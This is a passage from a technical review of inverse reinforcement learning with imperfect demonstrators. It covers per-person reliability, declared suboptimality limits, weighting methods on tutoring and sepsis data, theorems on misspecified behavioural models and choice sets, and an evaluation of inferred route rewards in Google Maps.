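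In the Boltzmann model, this means giving each person a separate reliability β. Suppose one driver takes the river road on 95% of mornings and another on 60%. A single β fitted to both drivers would predict 77.5%, which describes neither. With separate values, the first driver's β is about 7.3 times the second's, so the first driver's choices carry more weight where the two disagree. In simulations with demonstrators of varying quality, Beliaev and Pedarsani's method improved on maximum entropy IRL by an average of 30.3%.

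However, the log shows how consistent people are, not how skilled they are. A driver who takes the main road out of habit on 95% of mornings is as consistent as the one who takes the river road. If most drivers in the log share this habit, the model fits best when it assigns the main road the higher reward and treats the river drivers as unreliable. Brown and colleagues note a similar limit in earlier methods that detect poor demonstrations without labels, since these methods need experts to be in the majority.

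### Declaring how far each person may fall short

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the noise model with a limit εₖ, stated by the analyst, on how far each demonstrator k's performance can fall short of the best possible. The method rules out any reward under which demonstrator k would fall short by more than εₖ.

In the commuter example, the river road scores 5w − 24 and the main road scores −20. Suppose Ann always takes the river road, and the analyst is sure that she loses at most 0.5 points by it. The main road can then be better by at most 0.5, so w is at least 0.7. Suppose also that Ben always takes the main road and loses at most 2 points. The river road can then be better by at most 2, so w is at most 1.2. Together, these bounds put w between 0.7 and 1.2, even though neither driver has to be optimal.

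For a general MDP, Kim and colleagues describe each demonstrator by an occupancy measure dₖ, scaled so that its entries add up to 1. The suboptimality gap under a reward r is

SubOpt(r, dₖ) = max over d of (r·d) − r·dₖ

where d ranges over the occupancy measures of all possible policies. Rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1 over all state-action pairs. Without some such rule, an analyst could satisfy any limit by making every reward tiny.

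The maximum in this formula makes it awkward to search for rewards that satisfy every limit. Kim and colleagues get round this by introducing a value v(s) for each state and requiring

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a)v(s′) for every state s and action a

(1 − γ) Σ μ₀(s)v(s) − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k

where μ₀(s) is the probability of starting in state s. The first condition ensures that v(s) is at least as high as the best total achievable from s. The second then keeps each demonstrator within the declared distance of that best total. Both conditions are linear in r and v, so a linear program can search the whole set efficiently.

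The final set is the intersection of the demonstrators' feasible reward sets, so it contains only the rewards that satisfy every limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and shrinks it only if that person falls short by more than their limit under some reward still in the set. For example, if a third driver always takes the main road and has a limit of 3 points, their trips rule out no rewards beyond those Ben's trips already exclude, but with a limit of 1 point the same trips would lower the maximum w to 1.

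The range for w doesn't depend on how many people behave the same way, so a hundred more drivers exactly like Ben would leave it unchanged. In maximum entropy IRL, they would outweigh Ann, and Kim and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the analyst assigns the weaker drivers a lower β in advance. Suppose a careful driver with β = 10 takes the better road 95% of the time, while each of the others has β = 1 and always takes the worse road. Ten of the others are enough to reverse the inferred preference.

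Kim and colleagues also construct a case in which T-REX learns a badly wrong reward from correct rankings. The rankings place one good and two mediocre demonstrations above a bad one but do not order the good one relative to the mediocre ones, and T-REX assigns all the reward to the mediocre action. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Kim and colleagues' own method is given the information that the good demonstrator is optimal in this example.

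### Two guarantees

Both recovery guarantees from Kim and colleagues assume that the declared limits do not exclude the true reward. The error they measure is the furthest the truly optimal policy could fall short of optimal under any reward left in the set. If this error is zero, that policy is optimal under every remaining reward.

The first guarantee depends on having good demonstrators. It says that the error is at most

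‖d − d\*‖₁ + ε

where d\* is the optimal policy's occupancy measure, d is any weighted average of the demonstrators' measures, and ε is the same average of their limits. The double bars with a subscript 1 add up the absolute differences. If someone spends 5% of their time on the wrong state-action pairs, the distance is 0.1, and with a limit of 0.05 the error is at most 0.15. Averages help because several people with different faults can be closer to the optimum together than any one of them is alone.

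The second guarantee does not require any demonstrator to be close to optimal. A reward is bad if the optimal policy falls short by more than δ under it. For each bad reward, the theorem requires a reference reward under which the optimal policy is optimal, and a demonstrator whose shortfall under the reference reward is within δ of the declared limit. Switching from the reference reward to the bad one must also increase the optimal policy's lead over that demonstrator. The demonstrator's shortfall then exceeds the limit, which rules out the bad reward. If these conditions hold for every bad reward, the error is at most δ.

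These conditions are much harder to meet than they look. Under a reward that is positive for one action the optimal policy never takes and zero for all others, the optimal policy has zero return and cannot outperform any demonstrator. It did at least as well as every demonstrator under the reference reward, so changing the reward cannot have increased its advantage. The theorem therefore applies only if δ is at least as large as the share of time that some policy could spend on such an action. In a problem with a single decision, that share is 1, which is the largest possible error, so the guarantee is empty.

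### A grid with portals and a test on a language model

Kim and colleagues tested the idea on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that can each carry the agent from one square to another. In the harder of two experiments, each demonstrator knew about only one portal and otherwise walked to the goal as if there were none. Adding demonstrators therefore increased the number of portals used but did not improve any individual demonstrator. The researchers recorded 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each demonstrator, set every limit to 0.1 and averaged the results over 20 random maps.

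| Experiment | Method | Error with 1 demonstrator | Error with 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each demonstrator knows one portal | Declared limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each demonstrator knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each new demonstrator knows one portal more | Declared limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each new demonstrator knows one portal more | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

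Maximum entropy IRL barely improved in the first experiment because 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignore any given portal, and the method follows the majority. The method with declared limits did far better. Kim and colleagues attribute this to their second guarantee, but an agent on this grid could walk to a central square and repeat a useless action there for about 60% of its discounted time. The guarantee therefore cannot bound the error below about 0.6, and the good result must have another explanation.

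The way the method picks one reward from the set may be part of the explanation. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it would score perfectly on the error measure alone. To avoid such rewards, Kim and colleagues choose the reward that puts the demonstrators' average performance furthest above that of a baseline policy that the analyst believes is much worse. The analyst therefore supplies an example of bad behaviour as well as the limits.

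The baseline matters even more in their second test, which used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The task was to answer arithmetic questions by writing a list of calls to five tools, such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The win rate was how often the trained model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. The method with declared limits averaged 0.702, rising from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 0.323, which is worse than guessing.

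The baseline here was an answer with "unknown" in place of every tool name. This baseline directly marks the demonstrators' most common mistake as bad, information that maximum entropy IRL didn't have. The result shows that limits combined with a well-chosen baseline work, but it doesn't show how much the limits contribute. The test also only compares scores for ready-made answers, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on the inferred reward would write better ones.

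### When a declared limit is wrong

If a limit is too generous, the range of possible values for w gets wider but still contains the true value. For example, if the analyst allows Ben a loss of 10 points instead of 2, the maximum w rises from 1.2 to 2.8.

A limit that is too strict can exclude the true value. Suppose the true w is 2, so that Ben loses 6 points by avoiding the river. If the analyst assumes he loses at most 2 points, the maximum for w is still 1.2, and more trips will not correct this. If a reliable driver's trips also show that w is at least 1.5, no value of w satisfies both limits. The analyst would then know that something is wrong, but not which driver they had overrated. Ann's looser limit, a minimum of 0.7, does not contradict Ben's, so the analyst would report a range of 0.7 to 1.2 with no sign that it excludes the true value.

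Adding many weak demonstrators therefore does not harm the intersection, but overrating even one demonstrator can exclude the true reward from it. The limits are also hard to set, because each one caps how far a demonstrator may fall short of the best possible performance, measured in units of an unknown reward. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown limits by starting with generous values and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. They used 0.1 for every demonstrator in both tests. The guarantees do not automatically apply to limits tuned this way, because the chosen values may rule out the true reward.

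*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) already used declared limits, but it also requires one expert to be exactly optimal. If Ann is that expert, w is at least 0.8, and Ben's limit again gives a maximum of 1.2. This rules out w = 8, which Ann's trips alone could not do. A weaker expert adds information by showing that an action the best expert avoids cannot be too much worse than the best one.

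Poiani and colleagues prove that weaker experts constrain the reward only through actions that they take and the optimal expert does not. A weaker expert who always acts as the optimal one does adds nothing, and neither does one whose shortfall from optimal is so loosely bounded that any reward would satisfy the bound. The most useful expert to add is one who behaves very differently from the optimal expert and still does nearly as well. The need for an optimal expert is easy to state for racing drivers, Poiani and colleagues' example, but few hospitals could say which of their doctors is exactly optimal.

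### Weighting students by how much they learned

Islam takes a less formal approach in two methods for tutoring and hospital data. The first, HALIDE, gives every demonstration a weight between 0 and 1. For students, the weight depends on

gain = (score after − score before) / √(1 − score before)

with scores between 0 and 1. Islam standardises the gains to z-scores and passes them through a sigmoid curve, so that weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−αz)). With α = 1, a student whose gain is one standard deviation above average gets a weight of 0.73, and one who is equally far below gets 0.27.

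Islam's selection of experts favours students who already knew the material, and the formula partly offsets this bias. The gain used in the weights is 0.32 for a student who goes from 0.9 to a perfect score and 0.35 for one who goes from 0.5 to 0.75. But the formula gives every decision by the same student the same weight, whether or not the decision helped.

HALIDE adds these weights to Islam's earlier method, THEMES, which divides each trajectory into phases and learns separate policies for different kinds of phase. Islam compared the two on 244 students, 94 of whom qualified as experts, by training on earlier semesters and predicting choices in a later one. He also used records from two American hospital systems, Christiana Care and Mayo Clinic, and from the MIMIC intensive-care database to predict treatment decisions for patients at risk of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure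 caused by infection.

The table gives two scores for each dataset. F1 combines the share of predicted actions that are correct with the share of real actions that the model predicts, and a perfect score is 1. AUC measures how well the model's probabilities separate actions people took from those they didn't, and 0.5 is chance level.

| Training data (F1 / AUC) | Tutoring | Christiana Care | Mayo Clinic | MIMIC |
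|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only, unweighted (THEMES) | 0.742 / 0.803 | 0.696 / 0.725 | 0.643 / 0.622 | 0.848 / 0.845 |
| Experts only, weighted | 0.752 / 0.813 | 0.722 / 0.742 | 0.679 / 0.616 | 0.846 / 0.845 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 0.716 / 0.769 | 0.654 / 0.679 | 0.660 / 0.622 | 0.852 / 0.858 |
| Everyone, weighted (HALIDE) | 0.782 / 0.827 | 0.627 / 0.700 | 0.678 / 0.632 | 0.869 / 0.874 |

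Islam concludes that adding weak demonstrations without ranking them makes the results worse. This is true of the tutoring data, where F1 fell from 0.742 to 0.716, and of Christiana Care, but at Mayo Clinic and in MIMIC the extra data did no harm even without weights. The effect also depends on the method. Adding the weak students to the tutoring data raised F1 from 0.695 to 0.723 for energy-based distribution matching, a simpler method that doesn't divide trajectories into phases.

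Keeping all the demonstrations and weighting them gave the best scores for tutoring and MIMIC, but leaving out the weak ones worked better at Christiana Care. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between test runs. For tutoring, the standard deviation of F1 across semesters was 0.05 to 0.08.

All these scores measure agreement with the people Islam selected as experts. They do not show that students would learn more, or that fewer patients would go into shock, if someone followed the policy. If the selection rule favours well-prepared students, a method can score higher by predicting what those students do.

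### Weighting single decisions

Islam's second method, CCHAL, is designed to identify which decisions in a trajectory mattered. It weights each decision by the product of two numbers, *credit* and *criticality*.

Credit assignment estimates the quality of each decision from the quality of whole trajectories. This method assumes that a trajectory's quality is the average of the quality of its decisions, and that similar actions in similar situations have similar quality. An action that occurs mainly in good trajectories therefore gets more credit than one that occurs equally often in good and bad ones.

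Criticality measures how differently successful and unsuccessful people act in a given situation. For each decision, CCHAL finds the 15 most similar moments in successful trajectories and the 15 most similar in failed ones, and compares the actions taken. Criticality is close to 0 if both groups act alike and gets closer to 1 the more their actions differ. The method compares patients only with others who started at a similar level of risk, so that it does not simply contrast the sick with the healthy.

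CCHAL learns its policies from the successful trajectories alone. It then uses the failures to infer a reward, with a weighted version of T-REX's loss that compares every success with every failure.

This makes the definition of failure very important for hospital data. Islam counts a visit as septic shock if it has a matching diagnosis code and the patient either had persistently low blood pressure or received any vasopressor to raise it. A trajectory can therefore be labelled a failure because the doctor gave the drug. If that happens often, the method will learn that successful doctors avoid vasopressors, even where the drug was the right treatment.

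| F1 / AUC | Tutoring | Christiana Care | Mayo Clinic | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THEMES | 0.755 / 0.868 | 0.668 / 0.614 | 0.838 / 0.645 | 0.936 / 0.935 |
| CCHAL | 0.767 / 0.893 | 0.675 / 0.693 | 0.861 / 0.670 | 0.935 / 0.934 |

CCHAL scored higher than THEMES on three datasets and about the same on MIMIC. Islam also writes that CCHAL outperforms HALIDE, but this comparison doesn't include HALIDE. Nor can the two methods be compared across the two tables, because THEMES has an F1 of 0.643 for Mayo Clinic in the first and 0.838 in the second, so the test conditions must have been different.

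Islam then removed credit, criticality and the comparison with failures one at a time. For tutoring, where each student makes only ten choices, this barely changed the results. For Mayo Clinic, removing any one of them reduced F1 from 0.861 to about 0.7. Islam takes this as evidence that all three are essential. But it is odd that a method with two of the three improvements does much worse than THEMES, which has none, and a difference in tuning could produce the same pattern.

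Islam also describes one patient at Christiana Care for whom CCHAL recommended treatment about seven hours before the clinician first gave any. He presents this as a possible benefit because the patient's vital signs were already abnormal. Each of those early recommendations counts as an error in the table's scores, and we cannot tell from the log what earlier treatment would have done.

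## What goes wrong when the model of the demonstrator is false

Every IRL method assumes a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions given a reward, then finds a reward that would have produced the recorded behaviour under that model. If the model is false, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even when the log is complete and accurate.

Suppose a person can have 1 unit of reward now or 3 units in five steps, and takes the 1. The person's discount factor is 0.7, so the later reward is worth only 3 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.50 to them now. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 infers that the later reward, x, satisfies 0.95⁵x ≤ 1, so x is at most about 1.29, when it is really 3.

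A noisy model can do worse. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, they take the 1 on 62% of occasions. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 infers from this split that 0.95⁵x = 0.50, so x ≈ 0.65, which makes the later reward the smaller of the two. If both rewards were available immediately, a planner using this estimate would choose the 1 for a person who wants the 3. Watching the person for longer would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

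Some false assumptions do little harm. An observer who assumed a discount factor of 0.8 would conclude only that x is at most 3.05, which is true. A wrong β is also fairly harmless, because it only rescales the reward. Villin and colleagues treat this error as one case of an expert who follows a slightly wrong reward. They prove that the learner's loss then grows only by the expert's shortfall, though more demonstrations cannot remove this extra loss.

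### Which false models an analyst can get away with

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) treats a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies. A person with the true reward R\* follows the policy g(R\*). The analyst assumes a different model f and, given unlimited data, finds a reward R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R\*). The assumed model is *robust to misspecification* with g if every such R_h is equivalent to R\*. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

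The definition has two further conditions. When the assumed model f is correct, the reward inferred with it must be equivalent to the true reward. The model must also be able to produce every policy that g produces, because otherwise the analyst might see behaviour that is impossible under f.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which demonstrators each standard model tolerates.

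| Assumed model | Tolerated if only the optimal policies have to be right | Tolerated if the whole ranking has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Anyone who sometimes takes every action and takes the optimal ones most often | Boltzmann-rational people with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | People who fit the model, with any weight on entropy |
| Optimal | Nobody else | Nobody else |

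The Boltzmann model is quite robust by the weaker standard. It still works for the driver who takes the wrong road out of habit on 20% of mornings, but it fails for one who misses the hidden sign so often that the main road becomes their usual route. It also fails for the impatient person above, because the action they take most often is not the best one at a discount factor of 0.95.

### Measuring how wrong a reward is

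Equivalence is all or nothing, so it cannot distinguish a slightly wrong reward from a disastrous one. Euclidean distance is no better. If one reward gives the river road 0.01 and the main road −0.01, and another swaps these values, the two are only about 0.03 apart even though they rank the roads in opposite orders. Scaling a reward of (1, −1) up to (100, −100) leaves the ranking unchanged, yet the distance between them is about 140.

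In their later work, Skalse and Abate therefore use the *STARC distance*, which removes the differences that have no effect on the ranking of policies:

1. Among all the rewards that differ from the first reward only by potential shaping and redistribution, find the one with the smallest length.
2. Divide it by its length, unless the length is zero.
3. Do the same for the second reward, and halve the ordinary distance between the two results.

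The distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. In between, it equals the sine of half the angle between the standardised rewards, so rewards at right angles are about 0.71 apart. A reward under which all policies are equally good is 0.5 from any reward that ranks some policies above others.

The STARC distance also bounds the loss from planning with a wrong reward. Suppose a planner switches to a policy that is at least as good under the inferred reward. The loss under the true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. Some such switch always loses at least a smaller constant times the distance, so the worst-case loss is small if and only if the distance is small.

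With this measure, a model is *ε-robust* if the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one.

### Small errors with large effects

Skalse and Abate first consider demonstrators whose policy is always close to the one the assumed model predicts. This case also covers policies estimated from a finite log. They prove that a small error in the policy is harmless only if the model turns very different rewards into clearly different policies. No continuous model, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, does this for all rewards.

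The simplest examples involve people who are nearly indifferent. With β = 1, a driver with rewards of 0.01 for the river road and −0.01 for the main road takes the river road on 50.5% of mornings. A driver with the opposite rewards takes it on 49.5%. An error of one percentage point can therefore produce a STARC distance of 1. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size does not prevent this. Rewards of 10.01 and 9.99 are about a thousand times larger but lead to the same 50.5%, because only the difference between them affects the choice.

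A nearly indifferent driver loses little, by their own standards, when a planner picks the wrong road, which makes this result less alarming. The problem also disappears if the analyst knows β and can rule out both people who are nearly indifferent between all policies and people whose preferences are so strong that they almost never err.

The theorem about discounting shows that an analyst using a standard model cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the person's. This holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next. Skalse and Abate add that published estimates of how people discount vary fairly widely, so some mismatch is likely.

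In the opening example, a small mismatch causes only a small error. If the person's discount factor were 0.94 instead of 0.7, the observer with the noisy model would estimate x at 2.85, close to the true 3. The theorem instead relies on large rewards that almost cancel. Suppose a detour brings a reward of 94.5 immediately and a reward of −100 one step later. A person with a discount factor of 0.94 values it at 94.5 − 94 = 0.5, so they take it. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 infers that the detour is worthwhile at 0.95, but its value there under the true reward is 94.5 − 95 = −0.5.

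The same limit of 0.5 applies if the analyst is wrong about where actions lead, even for a single action in a single state. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, where a step to the right takes the person straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. Both average 1, so with matching penalties for moves to the left, a person on the slippery grid behaves identically under either reward. An analyst who thinks the ground is firm will infer that the person likes moving straight right. But under the second reward, the person dislikes that move and would go left on firm ground.

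These theorems describe the worst case, so a single pair of rewards can make a model count as fragile even if inference works well for almost all others. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest restricting the rewards considered, for instance to simple ones. A restriction could exclude large rewards that cancel, but it helps only if it keeps the true reward.

### When the error stays in proportion

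Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study a restricted case in which the reward depends on parameters θ that the log would determine uniquely if the analyst had the right model. They measure the mismatch between the person's policy and the assumed one by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the person's actions, of the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities.

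Hong and colleagues' first theorem, which applies to continuous actions such as steering angles, is also negative. For any log, there is a demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to the assumed policy in every state and whose most likely actions are exactly those in the log, yet the squared error in the inferred θ is more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the demonstrator's probabilities only at the recorded actions. If the log contains an angle of 12.37°, this demonstrator strongly favours 12.37° but not 12.36° or 12.38°. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice, which seems right.

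Their second theorem is positive:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence in the states the person visits

The constant c comes from a condition called *strong log-concavity*, which requires the log probability of each action, as a function of θ, to curve downwards everywhere by at least c. Roughly, once an increase in a reward has made an action less attractive, a further increase cannot make it more attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better.

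The KL divergence is in turn at most proportional to the error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities. For discounting, the limit is

2|A| × R_max × |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*))

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward, γ̃ the assumed discount factor and γ\* the person's. For the opening example, with two actions and a largest reward of 3, this comes to 200. The actual divergence is about 0.4, since the person takes the 1 on 62% of occasions and the observer's model predicts 21%. The formula is therefore much too loose to estimate the damage, but it does show that the damage shrinks as the assumed discount factor improves.

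Hong and colleagues tested the theory on three gridworlds. In each, a simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or make a more dangerous trip past lava to a goal of unknown value. Some underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and others were short-sighted. In both cases the error in the inferred value increased with the KL divergence, but less than proportionally. The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, where the unknown was the position of the landing pad. The simulated players had wrong beliefs about the engines or had not finished learning the game.

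In one experiment, researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate all of them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then moved the assumed model in steps from near-optimal play to the imitation policy, and the error in the inferred position fell as the model got closer to the imitation. This is encouraging, but the experiment only tested models that moved directly towards a copy of the players' behaviour. An analyst who improves a model by guessing at people's biases may approach that behaviour less directly.

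Skalse and Abate object that the distance between parameters has the same defects as ordinary distance between rewards, that most real logs do not determine a unique reward, and that nobody has established when strong log-concavity holds. The last two objections are closely related. In the example of the commuter's two roads, many combinations of w and the cost per minute predict the same choices. The log probability is the same for all these combinations, so no positive c satisfies the condition. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem that violates it, and warn that inference could then go catastrophically wrong without anyone noticing.

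The two groups' results are compatible. Skalse and Abate rule out any guarantee that covers all rewards. Hong and colleagues show that the error in the inferred reward can stay proportional to the error in the demonstrator model when the log determines every parameter and behaviour responds smoothly to each of them. Each of Hong and colleagues' experiments has only one unknown number, so large rewards cannot cancel each other out. They can in a neural network that can assign any reward to any transition, so the experiments are weak evidence about rewards represented by such a network.

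### Options the person never had

A behavioural model also includes an assumption about which options the person was choosing between. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they did not notice a cheaper, larger one. An observer who thinks the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, a commuter who has never heard of the river road will seem to have rejected it.

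Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing routes across four grids containing lava. The observer inferred how the person felt about lava and time spent on the grid, then planned a route with the inferred reward. The table gives the average loss compared with an observer who knew the true options, so a negative number means the mistake helped.

| Options the observer assumes | Did the person have the best option? | Average loss |
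|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some wrongly added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some wrongly added | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most mistakes had no effect on the route. The average of 2.06 comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a loss of 24.7. In one example, the person took a long route through a lot of lava because their only alternative was slightly worse. The observer did not know about that alternative and compared the route only with shorter ones that crossed less lava, so the observer inferred that the person liked both lava and long routes, when the person disliked both.

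The losses of 0.04 and −0.04 have equal size and opposite sign because swapping the person's options with the observer's turns one kind of mistake into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is zero if the person would make the same choice from either list of options and each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse. The second condition tends to fail in real logs, where the mistakes are mostly in one direction. For example, a road map usually includes many roads that a driver doesn't know.

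Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few when in doubt. This works if the person had the best option, but it can fail otherwise. The observer assumed too many options in the peanut shopper's case, and also in another of their simulations, where the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The best route avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The observer wrongly assumed the person had considered and rejected it, and the loss was 0.67.

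### Irrational people can reveal more

If the observer knows exactly how a person departs from rationality, the departure can help the observer infer the person's reward. Suppose the later reward in the opening example is worth either 3 or 10. A patient person with a discount factor of 0.95 waits in both cases, so their choice doesn't distinguish the two values. A person with a discount factor of 0.7 waits only if the reward is worth more than about 5.9. An observer who knows this discount factor can therefore tell from one choice whether the reward is 3 or 10.

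Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including random noise, short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion. They created each by changing one part of the equation that a rational planner uses to calculate the value of a state. The observer knew the kind and degree of irrationality and calculated a probability for each candidate reward. On 20 small random problems, all kinds except loss aversion had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than rational behaviour did.

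In another simulation, a car merged into traffic while an observer tried to infer which of four candidate rewards its driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. Watching this driver gave the observer about as much information as halving the number of candidates would.

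The benefit depends on having the right model. When the observer assumed ordinary Boltzmann noise instead of the true irrationality, it could end up with worse probabilities than it had before seeing the behaviour. But the model did not have to be perfect. An observer who knew the kind of irrationality but not its degree often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. Even an observer who mistook one form of short-sightedness for another did better than one who ignored short-sightedness.

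Chan and colleagues' result is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem on small errors in discounting, because they averaged over a limited number of moderate rewards, while the theorem is about the worst possible reward. Their result suggests that a rough model of a known bias is worth having.

### Can the data reveal the bias as well?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an analyst who does not know a person's biases cannot infer both the biases and the reward from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases. The analyst sees only the policy p(R). For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, so observing the policy rules out no reward.

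When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They give three absurd explanations that fit any behaviour perfectly.

| How the person chooses | What the person values |
|---|---|
| Does the same thing whatever the reward | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever they actually do, 0 for anything else |
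| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever they actually do, 0 for anything else |

The second explanation uses the same reward as Lazzati and Metelli's formula for an optimal expert.

All three explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. Applying a planner to a reward takes one short instruction, so no pair of planner and reward can be much simpler than the policy it produces. Each of the three absurd pairs needs only a few instructions beyond the policy. A sensible explanation probably needs more, because it has to specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann give evidence that sensible explanations are more complex, but leave this as a conjecture.

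Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. If the sign of the reward in the correct explanation is reversed, and the planner reverses it again before planning, the new explanation predicts exactly the same behaviour. It needs only a few more instructions, but its reward is the opposite of what the person really wants. Observing the person in more environments would not help, because the two explanations agree in all of them. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen explanation the shortest.

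Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that analysts must add assumptions they cannot get from observation, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share some such assumptions. For example, assuming that people usually do better than chance by their own standards would rule out the possibility that someone wants the opposite of everything they do.

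Even with such assumptions, several tasks may not be enough to separate a bias from a preference. Suppose the analyst varies the delay in the opening example. A person with a discount factor of 0.7 and a later reward of 3 will wait three steps but not four, and so will a person with a discount factor of 0.95 and a later reward of 1.2. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations on similar tasks and, according to Hong and colleagues, found it difficult without prior knowledge. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling people's suboptimal behaviour assumes a fixed policy. However, a student or junior doctor may improve considerably over the period a log covers.

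Tasks with known rewards give a firmer basis for estimating the discount factor. If the analyst knows that the later reward is worth 3, a person who will wait three steps for it but not four, when the alternative is 1 unit now, must have a discount factor between 0.69 and 0.76. The analyst can then apply this range to tasks where the reward is unknown. If the same person takes 1 unit now over an unknown reward in five steps, the upper bound on that reward is between 3.9 and 6.2, instead of the 1.29 the first observer calculated.

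*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier studies that used tasks with known rewards to estimate people's reliability or their beliefs about how the world works. It proposes training a system to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without a behavioural model. Both approaches assume that people have the same biases in tasks with known rewards as in tasks where the rewards must be inferred.

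They also require someone to know the rewards. Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because researchers who ask people for their rewards may misjudge the biases in the answers. An experimenter can pay players for their score in a game, but a player may also want to finish early, and the analyst would mistake that preference for a bias.

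## Testing and optimising an inferred reward

Researchers can't observe a driver's true reward, so they usually hide part of the log and check how well the inferred reward predicts the hidden actions. This test catches a model that has only memorised its training trips, but it can't show that the inferred reward is correct. For example, if a commuter takes the river road on 80% of mornings, and any riverside weight w above 0.8 makes that road the best route, then w = 1 and w = 8 both predict it every morning and both score 80%.

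The hidden trips also share the defects of the training trips, so choosing the reward that matches more of them can select the wrong one. In the example of routes A and B, drivers prefer B, but mismatched trips raise A's share of the log from 40% to 58%. A reward that favours A therefore matches 58% of the hidden trips, while one that correctly favours B matches only 42%.

### What a route match measures

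*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* applied this kind of test to a network of 200 million road segments. Google's engineers inferred rewards from 110 million trips and tested them on another 10 million. Both sets came from the same two weeks of navigation data, split by date. For each test trip, the engineers found the highest-reward route between its endpoints. They counted a match only if this route agreed with the driven one on every segment, which is a strict standard because the average car trip has about 100 segments. They also measured overlap, the number of segments the two routes share divided by the number that appear in either.

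| Reward used to plan car routes worldwide | Exact matches | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted travel time | 38.9% | 65.4% |
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 69.1% |
| Inferred reward | 49.6% | 72.1% |

The engineers report a 15.9% improvement over the hand-tuned reward, a rise of about seven percentage points. For mopeds and scooters, which they tested in nine cities, the improvement was 24.1%. These gains are valuable for a service that recommends routes. About half the car trips still differ from the planned route, but some of these mismatches are unavoidable. Even a route planned with the commuter's true reward would not match the trip on the 20% of mornings when the commuter takes the main road.

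A reward can score well without describing what drivers want. In the nine cities, a neural network that calculated rewards from road features raised exact matches for cars from 42.7% to 46.3%. Adding a separate adjustable reward for each road segment raised them to 50.3%. These segment rewards can compensate for map errors. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment. That reward improves the routes, but it isn't evidence that drivers prefer gated roads. If someone corrected the map and kept the reward, the planner would probably send too many cars down that road.

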